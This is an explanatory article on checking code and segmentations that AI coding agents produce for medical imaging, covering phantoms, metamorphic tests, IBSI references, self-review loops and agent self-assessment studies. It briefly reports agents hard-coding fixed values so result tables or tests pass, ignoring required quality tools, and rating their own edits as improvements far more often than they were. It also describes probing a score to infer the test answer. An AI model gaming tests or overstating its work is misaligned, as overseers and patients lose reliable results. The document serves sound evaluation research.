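None of the 30 combinations needed human intervention, whereas the other frameworks needed one to nine interventions per dataset. A pipeline took 32 minutes to generate on average and cost about $20 to $40.

The scores also show that pipelines can pass the checks and still differ widely in accuracy. On BTCV, a set of abdominal CT scans, the pipeline from Qwen3-Coder scored 0.64 and the one from GPT-5.2 scored 0.77. Both corrected the orientation, resampled and normalised the scans, and used a 3D U-Net. GPT-5.2's pipeline also varied the intensities of the training scans, which may explain the gap, but so could different training settings or a fault in the code. Both pipelines passed the checks, and it became clear that one was much worse only when their outputs were compared with the reference masks. On OrganMNIST3D, which Zhao and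 colleagues consider the easiest task, the pipeline from Gemini 3 Pro was less accurate than those from all five other frameworks.

The researchers ran each configuration three times and reported only the best run. If 30% of runs contained a silent error that ruined the score, all three runs would fail only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), and the table would look almost free of errors. The 30% is an illustration, since the paper doesn't report the discarded runs. Choosing the best run also requires labelled test data, so a hospital that generated three programs for unlabelled scans would have no scores for choosing among the three sets of masks.

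### Code that runs and code that is correct

Zhao and colleagues measured what each part of AutoMedImg contributes by removing one part at a time while keeping the others. They used Claude Opus 4.5 and averaged the effects over the six datasets.

| Part removed | Extra human interventions | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset check | 0.10 | 3.3% |
| Design and formal checks | 0.57 | 4.7% |
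| Execution tests | 3.50 | 4.5% |
| Domain knowledge | 0.33 | 13.7% |
| Division into several agents | 1.33 | 10.2% |

Removing the execution tests added 21 interventions over the six datasets, by far the largest increase. Without the tests, faults such as mismatched tensor dimensions and incorrect function calls reached later stages, where people had to repair them. The 4.5% loss was measured after those repairs, so it understates how badly the code would have done without them. Removing the assembly check, which had a similar role, added 2.50 interventions.

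Removing the domain knowledge had the opposite effect. The pipelines needed little extra help, but performance fell by 13.7%, the largest loss in the study. Zhao and colleagues describe agents that used a generic resize, which destroyed the voxel spacing, or image operations from a library for ordinary photographs. The execution tests, which were still in place, didn't make up for the missing knowledge.

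Execution tests therefore seem to have mainly ensured that the code ran, while knowledge of imaging conventions did more to make it suitable for the scans. The figures don't measure silent errors directly, because domain knowledge also guides the choice of network and training method. A poor choice can lower the score even when the code does what its author intended.

### The test oracle problem

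AutoMedImg accepts a module when every test produces the expected output. If a language model supplies the expected output, its misunderstandings can end up in both the code and the test. This is a form of the test oracle problem, the difficulty of finding a trustworthy source for the correct answer.

Suppose a model writes a function that counts the voxels in a mask and divides by 1,000 to get millilitres, which is correct only if each voxel is 1 mm³. For the test, it creates a cube of 5 × 5 × 5 voxels and adds the line `assert volume_ml(mask) == 0.125`. This exact-value test passes because the function and the expected value both depend on the same voxel size. With voxels of 0.8 × 0.8 × 3.0 mm, the cube's volume would be 0.24 mL.

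Writing more tests this way doesn't help. The model could test cubes of 40 different sizes, and all 40 tests would pass for the same reason. A report that the function passed 40 of 40 tests would make it look much more reliable than it is.

Some tests take their expected answer from the program being tested. For example, the model runs a function, gets 5.0 mL and writes a test that requires 5.0 mL. Such a test can't show that the original result was right, but it is useful for a frozen program because it can show that a library update has changed the result.

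AutoMedImg separates the agent that writes the code from the agent that tests it, and gives the tester its own instructions. This should help when a mistake comes from the coding agent's conversation, but it helps less when the mistake comes from the language model's training, because each configuration appears to use one model for both jobs. A more reliable answer has to come from outside the model, for example from geometry, a measurement or other people's software.

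### A phantom with a known volume

Geometry gives the volume of a sphere without any reference to the code. A sphere with a radius of 10 mm has a volume of

4/3 × π × 10³ = 4,189 mm³, or 4.19 mL.

A short script builds a digital phantom of a sphere by marking every voxel whose centre lies within 10 mm of the sphere's centre, on a grid of 0.8 × 0.8 × 3.0 mm voxels. Each voxel has a volume of 1.92 mm³, so the sphere fills about 2,182 of them. Code that ignores the spacing counts each voxel as 1 mm³ and reports 2.18 mL. That answer passes tests that the volume is positive and that the mask and scan have the same shape, but it fails a comparison with the sphere's true volume of 4.19 mL.

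The comparison needs a tolerance because voxels can't follow a curved surface exactly. The marked voxels add up to about 4.22 mL when the sphere's centre is on a slice and about 4.17 mL when it is halfway between two slices. A tolerance of 5% accepts both volumes and easily rejects 2.18 mL.

The test should check the diameter too, because code that assigns the 3.0 mm spacing to the wrong axis gets the volume right but reports a diameter of 75 mm instead of 20 mm. A grid with three different spacings, such as 0.7 × 0.9 × 3.0 mm, would also reveal a swap of the two in-plane axes. A sphere looks the same after a flip, so the phantom also needs an asymmetric feature, such as a smaller sphere on the patient's left.

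The same phantom can test the intensity conversion. If the stored values inside the sphere should convert to 40 HU, a mean about 1,000 units too high shows that the code skipped the conversion, and a mean about 1,000 units too low shows that it applied the conversion twice.

What a phantom tests depends on where it enters the pipeline. Passing an array and a spacing to the volume function tests only the formula. Saving the phantom as a DICOM series and running the pipeline from the beginning also tests file reading, slice order and resampling. However, a network trained to outline livers won't detect a bare sphere, so the test has to supply a mask or replace the network with a simple threshold. The phantom then tests the steps around the network, which still needs its own test against reference masks.

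A person who understands the scans should choose the phantom's spacing and calculate the expected answers. This takes little time, and a team can reuse the phantom on every program a model writes, which is particularly useful when an agent writes new code for each patient. If every program accepts the same kind of input, the system can run each one on the phantom first and open the patient's scan only if the answers are right.

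### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test runs a program on an original and an altered input and checks whether the two results are related as expected. This is useful for real scans, where nobody knows the exact volume of a tumour but the effect of a change to the input is often predictable. For example, doubling all three voxel spacings in the header should make the volume 8 times larger. For the lesion from the opening section, correct code reports 9.6 mL before the change and 76.8 mL after it. Code that treats each voxel as a 1 mm cube reports 5.0 mL both times and fails the test.

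Many of the errors in reading and aligning scans have a test of this kind:

| Change to the input | Correct result | Fault that the test exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Double all three voxel spacings | Volume 8 times larger, diameter doubled | Code ignores the spacing |
| Double the distances between slice positions but leave the recorded thickness alone | Volume doubled | Code uses the thickness as the interval |
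| Give the slice files random names | No change | Code sorts slices by file name |
| Reverse the mask's left-right storage order and update its header to match | Same mean intensity in the mask | Code ignores the header's position matrix |

A metamorphic test compares two results, so an error that affects both equally can cancel out. If code uses the spacing correctly but divides by 100 instead of 1,000, every volume is ten times too large. Doubling all three spacings still makes the volume 8 times larger, so the test passes. A phantom of known volume would reveal the error.

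The choice of relation also matters. In PET, doubling the recorded dose should halve the SUV, but code that ignores radioactive decay would also pass this test. Moving the recorded injection time 110 minutes earlier is a better test for fluorine-18. If the header's Decay Correction field is START, half as much of the dose remains when the scan begins, so the SUV should double. If the field is ADMIN, the SUV should stay the same. Code that always corrects the dose, or never does, fails in one of the two cases.

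A language model can propose relations like these, but some may be false. For instance, it might expect texture contrast to double when the bin width halves, but contrast should increase about fourfold because it depends on squared differences between bin numbers. Someone still has to check each relation, although that is usually easier than working out the right answer for a whole scan.

### Reference values for radiomic features

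Geometry gives the correct values for volume and diameter, but not for most texture features. For those, IBSI publishes test images and reference values. Its manual, *Image biomarker standardisation initiative*, describes a digital phantom of 5 × 4 × 4 voxels, each a 2 mm cube. The mask excludes a few voxels, and the rest have grey levels of 1, 3, 4 or 6. The phantom needs no resampling or binning, so it tests only the feature formulas.

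The manual gives each feature a value, a tolerance and a grade for how strongly the participating teams agreed. The phantom's volume, calculated by counting voxels, is 592 mm³, with a tolerance of 4 mm³. This is 74 voxels of 8 mm³ each, so code that ignores the voxel spacing would report 74 mm³ and fail. Code that puts the spacings in the wrong order would still pass, because all three are 2 mm.

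The manual also gives a volume of 556 mm³ for the same region, calculated from a mesh of triangles over its surface. Both figures are correct under their own definitions, so the test's author has to know which definition the program uses. A test that compares a voxel count with the mesh value would reject correct code. Different names for the same feature can also cause mismatches. *Benchmarking features from different radiomics toolkits / toolboxes using Image Biomarkers Standardization Initiative* had to include a glossary matching the terms used by several programs in order to compare them fairly.

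A second IBSI test image is a CT scan of a patient with lung cancer. It comes with five sets of instructions for resampling, intensity limits and binning, so it also tests the image processing done before the feature formulas are applied. The tumour's mesh volume is 358 mL without resampling and 367 mL after resampling to 2 mm cubes. The manual warns that rounding can turn a mask value of 0.5 into 0.4999, which drops the voxel from the mask.

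When a final value is wrong, the manual recommends comparing intermediate values, including the image dimensions, voxel spacing, lowest and highest intensities, and number of voxels in the mask. A program can record these after loading, resampling and applying intensity limits. For example, if the lowest intensity is already near −2000 after loading, the fault is in the conversion to Hounsfield units, not the texture formula.

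The reference values are a consensus among specialists. According to *Understanding Sources of Variation to Improve the Reproducibility of Radiomics*, 25 teams calculated features on the digital phantom with their own software. At first, fewer than three teams matched on 76.8% of the features. By the end, at least six teams matched on 95.1% of the features for the phantom and 90.6% for the CT scan, which 15 teams analysed. *Integrating radiomics into holomics for personalised oncology* reports that agreement often took several rounds of discussion, debugging and rewriting. Since specialist teams disagreed this much at first, a plausible-looking texture function from a language model deserves little trust until it has passed the same test.

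Established programs that follow IBSI don't all match the reference values for every feature. In *Evaluating feature extraction reproducibility across image biomarker standardization initiative‐compliant radiomics platforms*, Shin, Sheen and colleagues (2025) ran three of these programs on the digital phantom. LIFEx came within 1% of the reference on every feature they assessed. PyRadiomics did so for 56 of its 81 texture features, and CERR for only 3 of its 13 shape features.

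Shin and colleagues report correlations above 0.999 on the 64 features that all three programs share, even though those features include kurtosis, on which PyRadiomics differs from IBSI by 3. A correlation across features with very different sizes depends mostly on the largest numbers and can hide an error in a small one. A test suite should therefore compare each feature with its own reference value and tolerance.

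The tolerance can also be so wide that a pass proves little. One feature measures the distance between a tumour's geometric centre and its intensity-weighted centre. In one of the five CT configurations, the reference value is 52.9 and the tolerance is 28.7, so a result could be off by half the reference value and still pass.

A match with the IBSI values is good evidence that a program calculates those features as the standard defines them, under the settings tested. It doesn't show that the program will read a hospital's files correctly or that its settings suit a particular study. *The ImSURE phantoms* notes that each of the two test images has only one region of interest. *Radiomics and the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI)* points out that feature values also change with the scanner settings, the image reconstruction and the way someone outlines the tumour. IBSI has since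 standardised image filters too, according to *Robust radiomics*, and these need their own tests.

The reference values are public, so the language model that wrote the code may have seen them in training, and an agent that can look them up could write them into its program to make a test pass. The physics agents that filled result tables with fixed values did something similar. A team can guard against this by also testing the code on an unpublished phantom, with expected values from an established library.

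### Quality tools that an agent may not rewrite

A team can also assign the measurement of quality to something other than the coding agent. *Towards a Virtual Neuroscientist* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called NEXUS that does this. Its agents write programs to prepare and analyse brain MRI scans, but those programs call ready-made functions built around established software. A separate quality-control agent decides which scans and results are good enough to use.

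The quality-control agent's instructions require it to calculate quality metrics with nine supplied functions instead of writing its own code. Some of these functions run MRIQC, an established program that measures the quality of raw brain scans. Others check particular steps, for instance by calculating brain volume after skull removal or measuring how well a scan matches a standard brain template. If the agent doesn't know where a file is, it must ask the supervising agent rather than guess or create synthetic data.

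This rule addresses the test oracle problem. Without it, an agent that misunderstood voxel spacing could repeat the mistake in its quality metric, and the metric would then not reveal the error. With supplied functions, every run uses the same definition of brain volume, which the developers can test once.

Supplied functions also made the system much more dependable, although the experiment covered all of them, not just the quality tools. On samples of 20 people from each of two datasets, the full system completed all ten runs with 11 errors and recovered from every one. When the agents had to use low-level commands or write their own versions, only two of ten runs finished and there were 89 errors. The other eight exceeded the 12-hour limit, so their failures were obvious. Han and colleagues' error types include code that runs normally but follows an incorrect procedure, but they don't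 count these errors separately from crashes.

The quality functions can miss errors that affect everyone. For large groups, the agent compares each person's values with the rest of the group and inspects images only for the most abnormal cases, such as the top 15% at each step. If a wrong header made every brain of about 1,200 mL measure 625 mL, no one would stand out from the group, and the outlines would still fit the brains in the images. A fixed lower limit for adult brain volume would catch the error.

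NEXUS has some protection against shared errors because it first tries each new pipeline on a small sample and inspects every image in that sample. In one run, all ten sample scans failed to line up with the brain template, and the system abandoned that pipeline. Inspection works only for errors that are visible in an image, so it would miss a wrong volume.

The ban on home-made metrics is also only an instruction. The agent can write files and run Python, so it could still calculate a metric in its own way. One of the errors Han and colleagues looked for was ignoring required tools and inventing alternatives. A stricter system would accept quality values only from the approved functions, much as *LesionAgent* keeps lesion measurements outside its language model's control.

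The supplied functions also need checking. The paper's list describes the skull-removal function as estimating the thickness of the brain's cortex, and the cortical-thickness function as moving a grey-matter map onto the template. This may be just an error in the published table, but the system selects functions by their names and short descriptions, so the same error in the working library could lead an agent to choose the wrong tool.

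## When a model reviews its own code

A language model can review code by reading the program and judging whether it does what the user asked. Unlike a test, this review does not need an expected answer. In a self-verification loop, the reviewer either accepts the program or lists its faults for the model that wrote it to correct. The loop ends when the reviewer accepts a version or the attempts run out. The loop's usefulness depends mostly on whether the reviewer has information that the model lacked when it wrote the program.

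### Four kinds of reviewer

The simplest form of review is to ask the model that wrote the code to look for mistakes in the same conversation. The model sees only the request, the code and its own earlier reasoning, so it has no new information about the task. This can be enough to catch a slip, such as code that reads the voxel spacing but never uses it. It is less likely to correct a misunderstanding. If the model has already written that dividing a voxel count by 1,000 gives millilitres, that statement stays in the conversation as support for the faulty formula.

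Reviewing the code in a separate session with the same model removes this problem, and AutoMedImg's tester agent apparently works this way. The reviewer receives the request and the code but not the conversation, so the first session's justification can't influence the review. The reviewer still has the same training and no new facts about the scan, and it may lack facts from the conversation. If the user mentioned earlier that every mask was on a grid of 1 mm cubes, `mask.sum() / 1000` is correct, but a reviewer without that message may reject it.

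A different model receives the same text but has had different training, so it may know a convention that the author doesn't.

A judge can also see the program's output, such as printed values, error messages, test results or an image of the mask. This output shows what the program did with a particular scan, which the judge can't learn by rereading the code. For the 9.6 mL lesion, a log with 5,000 voxels, a spacing of 0.8 × 0.8 × 3.0 mm and a volume of 5.0 mL gives the judge enough to find the mistake. A log with only the volume hardly helps, so asking the author to print intermediate values is worthwhile.

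### The share of accepted programs that are wrong

Let e be the share of programs that are wrong before review, s the share of wrong programs that the reviewer catches, and t the share of correct programs that it accepts. Wrong programs that get through make up e(1 − s) of the total, and correct ones make up (1 − e)t. The share of accepted programs that are wrong is therefore

e(1 − s) / [e(1 − s) + (1 − e)t].

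Suppose 200 of 1,000 programs are wrong and the reviewer accepts 90% of the correct ones, or 720. If it catches half of the wrong programs, it accepts the other 100, and 100 / 820 = 12.2% of the accepted programs are wrong. If it catches only 10%, it accepts 180 wrong programs, and 180 / 900 = 20% of the accepted programs are wrong, the same as before the review. In general, review lowers this share only if the reviewer rejects a larger share of the wrong programs than of the correct ones (s > 1 − t).

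Repeating the loop improves on this only if the reviewer's comments make the next version better. If each revised program is as likely to be wrong as the first, and the reviewer is as likely to catch the error, 12.2% of the accepted programs are still wrong.

Shared misconceptions lower s, the fraction of wrong programs that the reviewer catches. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of ordinary slips, but half of the wrong programs contain a misconception it shares, and it catches none of those. Then s falls from 0.80 to 0.40, and the share of accepted programs that are wrong rises from 5.3% to 14.3%.

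Adding a second reviewer with the same misconception barely changes the result. The first reviewer accepts 120 wrong programs, of which 20 contain slips and 100 contain the misconception. The second catches 16 of the slips and none of the programs with the misconception, and it also rejects 72 correct programs. The share of accepted programs that are wrong falls only from 14.3% to 13.8%. If the second reviewer did not have the misconception and caught 80% of all 120 wrong programs, the share would fall to 3.6%.

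A team can estimate s by planting faults in working programs and counting how many the reviewer finds. If it finds 25 of 50, s probably lies between about 0.36 and 0.64, which in the example above means that 9% to 15% of accepted programs are wrong. The estimate applies only to the kinds of fault the team planted, so it is a poor guide to faults caused by a misconception that the team shares with the model.

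### Self-correction with and without outside feedback

In 2023, Xinyun Chen and colleagues introduced self-debugging, in which a model explains its own code and then revises it based on the results of running it. The method helped more when the model had unit tests to run. Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models seldom improved their answers to reasoning problems when asked to reconsider them without outside feedback, and sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. In a 2024 survey, Ryo Kamoi and colleagues similarly concluded that self-correction works mainly when reliable feedback comes from outside the model.

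Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in general software. In *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*, they gave four open models 100 short C programming tasks. Depending on the model, 46% to 65% of the programs passed the tests. Each model then judged its own programs and those of the other three, and the models were very poor at detecting errors. When shown which tests had failed, the models repaired 59% of the incorrect programs. With reports from Infer, a tool that looks for unsafe code without running it, they repaired 89% of the safety problems.

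The researchers found no sign that the models favoured their own code. This suggests that a different model isn't a better reviewer merely because it didn't write the code, and that any advantage has to come from different knowledge. Some models also leaned strongly towards one verdict, which overall accuracy can hide. If 20% of programs are wrong, a reviewer that accepts everything is right 80% of the time. The reviewer in the earlier example, with s = 0.50 and t = 0.90, is right only slightly more often, at 82%, but it reduces the share of wrong programs among those accepted from 20% to 12.2%.

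Dolcetti and colleagues used Llama 3, Gemma 7B and Mixtral, which are much weaker than current models, so their finding of poor detection may no longer hold. A stronger model probably still needs outside information, because it can't tell from the code alone whether a particular mask is on a 1 mm grid.

Feedback from running the code has a weakness of its own. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, analysed 86,726 programs that had failed to compile or had crashed. Seven models wrote them in C, C++, Java and Rust as solutions to programming contest problems. The researchers also examined what happened when a model received feedback after testing and had up to two more attempts:

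| Original error | Error remains | Error gone, but tests fail | All tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 19.6% | 68.0% | 12.4% |
| Undeclared variable | 23.6% | 71.0% | 5.3% |
| Incompatible parameter types | 33.7% | 58.5% | 7.8% |
| Uninitialised variable | 21.8% | 62.8% | 15.4% |
| Crashes, by type | about 60–75% | about 20–35% | about 3–10% |

For the crashes, the middle column counts programs that ran after the revision but gave incorrect output. Roughly seven to nine in ten of the crashing programs that ran after feedback were still wrong, so a visible failure had become an error that only a test could expose. The study used contest problems and didn't include the newest models, so its rates shouldn't be applied directly to imaging code. It also left out programs that ran normally from the start but gave wrong answers, so it doesn't show how common silent errors are.

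The programming language affects how many faults produce any feedback. Numeric overflow, where a result is too large for its data type, caused about 44% of the crashes in Rust but about 5% in the other languages. Rust checks for overflow in its debug mode, whereas C, C++, Java and NumPy arrays continue with a wrong number. CT scans often use 16-bit integers, whose highest value is 32,767, so squaring a voxel of 200 HU gives −25,536 instead of 40,000. The program reports no error, and a judge would see the fault only if the log included the range of values after that step.

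### A five-round loop on imaging code

*Imaging-101* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a revision loop on imaging programs. The benchmark has 57 tasks from six sciences, 22 of them medical: 11 in MRI, five in CT and other X-ray imaging, three in ultrasound, and one each in PET, photoacoustic imaging and electrical impedance tomography. Most involve reconstruction, which turns a scanner's raw measurements into an image. A mistake there would affect the scan before a segmentation pipeline starts.

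Each agent received a description of the problem and the raw data, then wrote and ran a complete program. It then received the program's full printed output, including error messages, along with a history of earlier errors, and could revise the code for up to five rounds. To pass, a reconstruction generally had to come within about 10% of the reference solution on two measures of image accuracy.

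Claude Opus 4.6 passed 29.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 19.3%, and the two weakest of the seven models passed 7.0%. These rates cover all 57 tasks, including those on black holes and earthquakes, so they don't measure success on medical code alone. Successful runs averaged 1.45 to 2.75 rounds, depending on the model, which suggests that most repairs happened early. The commercial agent Claude Code passed 56.1%, but it could also install software and explore the files freely, so its higher pass rate can't be attributed to better review.

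The loop worked when mistakes left visible signs. In one CT task, an agent had to reconstruct an image from X-ray measurements taken at only 30 angles. Its first versions had errors in both the scanner model and the reconstruction method, but by the fifth round it had a working program. Chen and colleagues report that the agent used mismatched array shapes and poor image scores to guide its repairs. If those scores came from the hidden reference image, the agent had feedback that would not be available for a new patient.

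In one MRI task, a model wrote code to estimate T2, a tissue property, by fitting a curve to a series of images. The code stopped when the fitting error no longer changed between steps, but it also counted steps that it had rejected. Two rejections in a row looked like no change, so the code stopped early and marked its result as converged, even though the T2 values were far from the truth. A judge that relied on the log would have accepted them.

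The researchers also tested individual functions, giving each model the plan, the tests and up to ten rounds. The most common cause of failure, at 42.1%, was internally consistent code that used a different sign, scale, axis order or normalisation from the reference. Such code often produced images that looked right and passed simple checks.

The clearest example of a shared misconception is in combining signals from several MRI receiver coils. Each coil is more sensitive to some parts of the body than others, and the benchmark's reference formula allows for this:

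combined image = Σ (S̄c × imagec) / √(Σ |Sc|²),

where Sc is the sensitivity of coil c at a given point and S̄c is its complex conjugate. All seven models left out the divisor. Where the sum of squared sensitivities is 1, this makes no difference, but where it is 0.25, the image is half as bright as the reference. The output has the right shape and data type, and only a comparison with reference values reveals the fault.

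Using any of the other six models as the reviewer would therefore have been unlikely to help. A separate session with Claude Opus 4.6 would also have helped little, because the model repeated the fault in 47 of 50 independent runs. At that rate, if a team asked it to write the program twice, both versions would be wrong 88% of the time and both right 0.4% of the time. If the team accepted the result whenever the two versions agreed, it would almost always accept a program with the fault.

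Chen and colleagues take the three successful runs as evidence that the model had the necessary knowledge but seldom used it. If so, a specific instruction to check the coil normalisation should work better than a general request to look for errors. *MRFoundry* (2026) offers some support for this, although it gave the guidance to the agents doing the work rather than to a reviewer. Across ten models, adding written MRI guidance raised completed core trials from 162 to 188 out of 240. The benefit varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 22 of its 24 trials both with and without the guidance.

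Reviewing the plan before writing code may also help. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 13 of the 29 *Imaging-101* tasks for which it had written a correct plan, but only 4 of the other 28. Some of that gap may arise because difficult tasks lead to both bad plans and bad code. To judge the plans, a language model listed their differences from a reference plan, and two experts independently decided whether each part was acceptable. A reviewer of new code usually has no such reference.

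Letting a reviewer read the author's reasoning can be risky. In their plans for a microscopy task, several models named the standard reconstruction method and then argued against it, for example by claiming that a general optimiser was the industry standard. A reviewer that saw this explanation might find it more convincing than the code alone.

### Independent review and auditable records

AMID, a multi-agent system for building medical imaging models, doesn't allow an agent to approve its own work. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development*, a preliminary report. When a worker agent finishes an attempt, it submits a commit, a saved version of the code with a unique identifier. A reviewer agent then evaluates that exact version outside the worker's session.

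The reviewer checks that the attempt used the permitted data and the right validation split, that it calculated the metric correctly, and that the prediction files are complete and not copies of an earlier submission. Attempts that fail these checks can still help the agents diagnose a problem, but the system can't select them as the final model. Each attempt's record links the score to the commit, the agent, the validation rules and the output files, so a person can trace a result to the code that produced it.

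These checks directly address some silent errors, such as a patient appearing in both the training and validation data, or an agent selecting the lowest score when higher is better. They protect less well against a wrong tumour volume, which a program can produce even when its split, Dice score and files are all correct.

Liu and colleagues tested AMID with GPT-5.5 on the 20 challenges in *ReX-MLE*. AMID produced a valid result on every challenge, beat the best of the three earlier agents on 19 and tied on the other. Its Dice score for outlining strokes was 0.71, compared with 0.04 for the best of those agents in the original benchmark.

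Much of that improvement may come from the newer language model. The earlier agents ran on GPT-5 in the original comparison, so Liu and colleagues also tested them with GPT-5.5 on three tasks. In outlining tissue on microscope images, two of those agents had scored 0.00 and the third had failed, but with GPT-5.5 the best scored 0.52, close to AMID's 0.56. AMID still had a large lead in detecting abnormal teeth, at 0.49 compared with 0.08, which the researchers attribute to its use of dental anatomy to number the teeth. They didn't test AMID without its reviewer, so the reviewer's contribution is unknown. They caution that success in these challenges doesn't establish safety for patient care.

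A traceable record can still be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), which discusses agents in general, argues that a team should fix the rule for accepting a result and decide who writes each record before the check. It also distinguishes unaltered records from complete ones. If an agent made 20 attempts and recorded only the best, the commit for that attempt would be genuine, but the score would overstate how well the agent performed. The paper doesn't test these conditions in practice.

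In *Can Coding Agents Build Robust Baselines?*, Moris and Orlando (2026) had a person review the work. Their workflow surveys the literature and proposes a plan, then writes the code, then runs a series of experiments. After each stage, a researcher examines the files it produced, approves the proposed implementation and starts the next experiments. The workflow records rejected experiments as well as successful ones. On one dataset, it accepted 17 and rejected 13.

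The system used Claude Sonnet 4 on four tasks with microscope images and pictures of skin lesions. It placed 6th of 15 on both microscope tasks with a public ranking and 31st of 125 on skin lesions, and each model took two to seven days to develop. The researcher never had to edit the modelling code by hand. That could mean the code was sound or the review missed faults, and Moris and Orlando don't report how many errors the review caught. The images were two-dimensional, so the tasks didn't test whether the researcher would notice a wrong slice interval or a reversed axis order.

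The workflow's data split shows what such a review can miss. Three of the four tasks used images without patient identifiers, so the code assigned individual images at random to training and validation, which allows leakage if some patients contributed several images. Final test scores on those tasks were between 0.04 and 0.09 lower than validation scores. On the fourth task, the code kept all regions from one slide together, and the difference was less than 0.01. Leakage would produce this pattern, but so would choosing the best of many experiments on a small validation set. The small difference on the fourth task may also reflect that its test set came from the same data release as its training images. The researcher could see from the files that the split was random, but without patient identifiers couldn't check whether it had separated the patients.

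## When a model inspects its own segmentations

A model that can read images can check a segmentation program without relying on its code, by comparing the program's mask with the scan and editing whatever looks wrong. This check needs no reference mask, so a hospital could run it on new patients. In November 2026, Cao and colleagues tested it on coding agents that had built the segmentation programs themselves.

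### Programs close to nnU-Net on 2D images

The four agents were Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex. Nine of the 13 tasks used 2D images and four used 3D scans. Each agent worked in a sandbox without network access or a graphics processor. In the main setting, it had eight hours and could train neural networks from scratch. In another, it had four hours and could use only classical methods, without neural networks. Two smaller settings added a pretrained segmentation model. There were 91 runs in total.

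In the main setting, the best programs averaged a Dice of 0.602 on the 2D tasks, or 99% of nnU-Net's 0.605. On the 3D tasks they averaged 0.664, or 85% of its 0.779. Like AutoMedImg's scores, these averages use only the best run on each task. The median run reached 95% of nnU-Net's score in 2D and 82% in 3D. Some of the tasks are very hard, so a program can match nnU-Net and still produce poor masks. In 2D, 24% of the agents' masks scored below 0.5, compared with 26% of nnU-Net's.

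The same model then reviewed its frozen program's masks for 50 test cases per task. It reviewed each case in a new session, where it received the original image beside a copy with the mask's outline drawn on it. For 3D scans, it received slices from several directions. It could rerun the program with different settings or write code to edit the mask, for up to five rounds. After each round it rated the mask from 0 to 100, and at the end it chose which version to submit. It never had access to the reference mask or a true score.

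### Gains from looking at the masks

Across the 91 runs, self-review improved every measure the researchers used. They counted a mask as failed if its Dice was below 0.5. The size error was the difference from the reference volume (or area, in 2D), divided by the reference value.

| Measure | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Dice of the worst tenth of masks | 0.173 | 0.264 |
| Median HD95 | 34.2 | 26.1 |
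| Median size error | 39% | 30% |
| Failed masks | 32.3% | 28.8% |

The improvement in the worst tenth is real but slightly overstated, because these masks were chosen by their Dice before review, and a mask that starts at 0.05 can hardly get worse. The mean over all masks, which doesn't have this problem, rose by 0.027.

After self-review, 1,985 of 12,336 masks improved and 984 worsened. Scores for 569 failed masks rose above 0.5, while scores for 185 acceptable masks fell below it. A team that adopted self-review would therefore get better masks on average but damage some acceptable ones without knowing which.

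Most of the successful edits removed tissue that the program had wrongly included. Precision, the share of a mask that lies inside the reference, rose from 0.610 to 0.654. In outlining coronary vessels on X-ray images, the failure rate fell from 10.3% to 1.0%. These faults are easy to see in an overlay, and the agents found nearly all of them in the first round.

### Overrated revisions

The agents were much worse at telling whether an edit had helped. They changed their prediction in 2,107 cases and gave the new version a higher rating in 1,908 of them, or 91%. The true Dice had risen in only 1,048, or 50%. Even if every real improvement was among the cases the agents rated higher, at least 860 of their 1,908 claimed improvements were wrong. In one case the rating rose from 45 to 65 while Dice fell from 0.85 to 0.46. (These figures count cases, which can contain several masks, so they can't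 be compared directly with the 1,985 and 984 masks above.)

Cao and colleagues describe the 50% as no better than a coin flip, which fits the edits better than the agents' judgement. The agents' ratings changed in the same direction as Dice 66.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure was 69.6% for the Claude models and 55.4% for the GPT models. The ratings therefore carried some information about revisions, but too little to rely on.

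The ratings were more useful for comparing different patients. Their rank correlation with true Dice was 0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical order. A team could use such ratings to decide which masks a person should review first.

### Feedback from the true Dice

To find out how much the missing information mattered, the researchers compared several kinds of review on 14 program-task pairs. Within each pair, every kind of review started from the same masks for the same 20 cases and used the same editing tools. In one kind, the agent learned the true Dice score of its mask after every round but still had no access to the reference mask.

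| Condition | Mean Dice |
|---|---|
| Frozen program, no review | 0.659 |
| Self-review | 0.689 |
| Review with the true Dice | 0.790 |
| nnU-Net on the same masks | 0.765 |

The average gain from self-review was modest, and most pairs gained less than that. More than half of the total gain came from two pairs, both on a dataset of heart masses in ultrasound, where Dice rose by more than 0.11. The median gain was about 0.015. On CAMUS, another set of heart ultrasound images, self-review lowered the program's Dice from 0.886 to 0.875.

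With the true Dice, all 14 pairs improved substantially. The agents rescued 85% of the failed masks, compared with 30% under self-review.

A single number can help this much because it shows whether an edit was correct when the image does not. If a lesion's reference mask and a program's mask each contain 5,000 voxels and overlap in 4,000, Dice is 0.80. Suppose the agent suspects that a patch of 500 voxels at the edge of its mask is normal tissue and removes it. Dice rises to 0.84 if the patch was outside the lesion and falls to 0.74 if it was inside. The agent can therefore tell after one round whether the removal was right, whereas under self-review it has only two outlines that may look equally plausible.

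The score can also reveal the size and rough position of the reference mask. Suppose an agent submitted a mask covering an entire image of 10,000 pixels and received a Dice of 0.10. It could calculate that the reference contains about 526 pixels, then submit a mask covering the left half to find how many of them lie there. The paper doesn't report that any agent did this.

A hospital could not reproduce the agents' lead over nnU-Net, because the agents received up to five scores calculated from the test answers, while nnU-Net made one attempt and received none. A new patient has no reference mask, so no score can be calculated. Cao and colleagues say clearly that the condition with scores is a diagnostic upper bound, but they also write in the abstract that the agents surpass nnU-Net, which a reader could easily take as a claim about deployment. The relevant comparison for deployment is 0.689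 for self-review against 0.765 for nnU-Net. Ten of the 14 programs used only classical methods, which partly explains why they started so far behind.

Requiring agents to complete more rounds helped much less than giving them the true Dice score. On four tasks, the researchers made agents complete all five rounds without a score. Mean Dice rose by 0.004 from the second round to the fifth, compared with 0.119 when agents received the true Dice. Of 34 masks that had failed at the start, agents rescued 10 in the forced rounds, 9 with ordinary self-review and 32 with the true Dice.

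The best versions from each self-review session in the study still averaged only 0.702, so the difficulty wasn't simply choosing among good attempts. The agents needed the score while they were editing to know which changes to build on.

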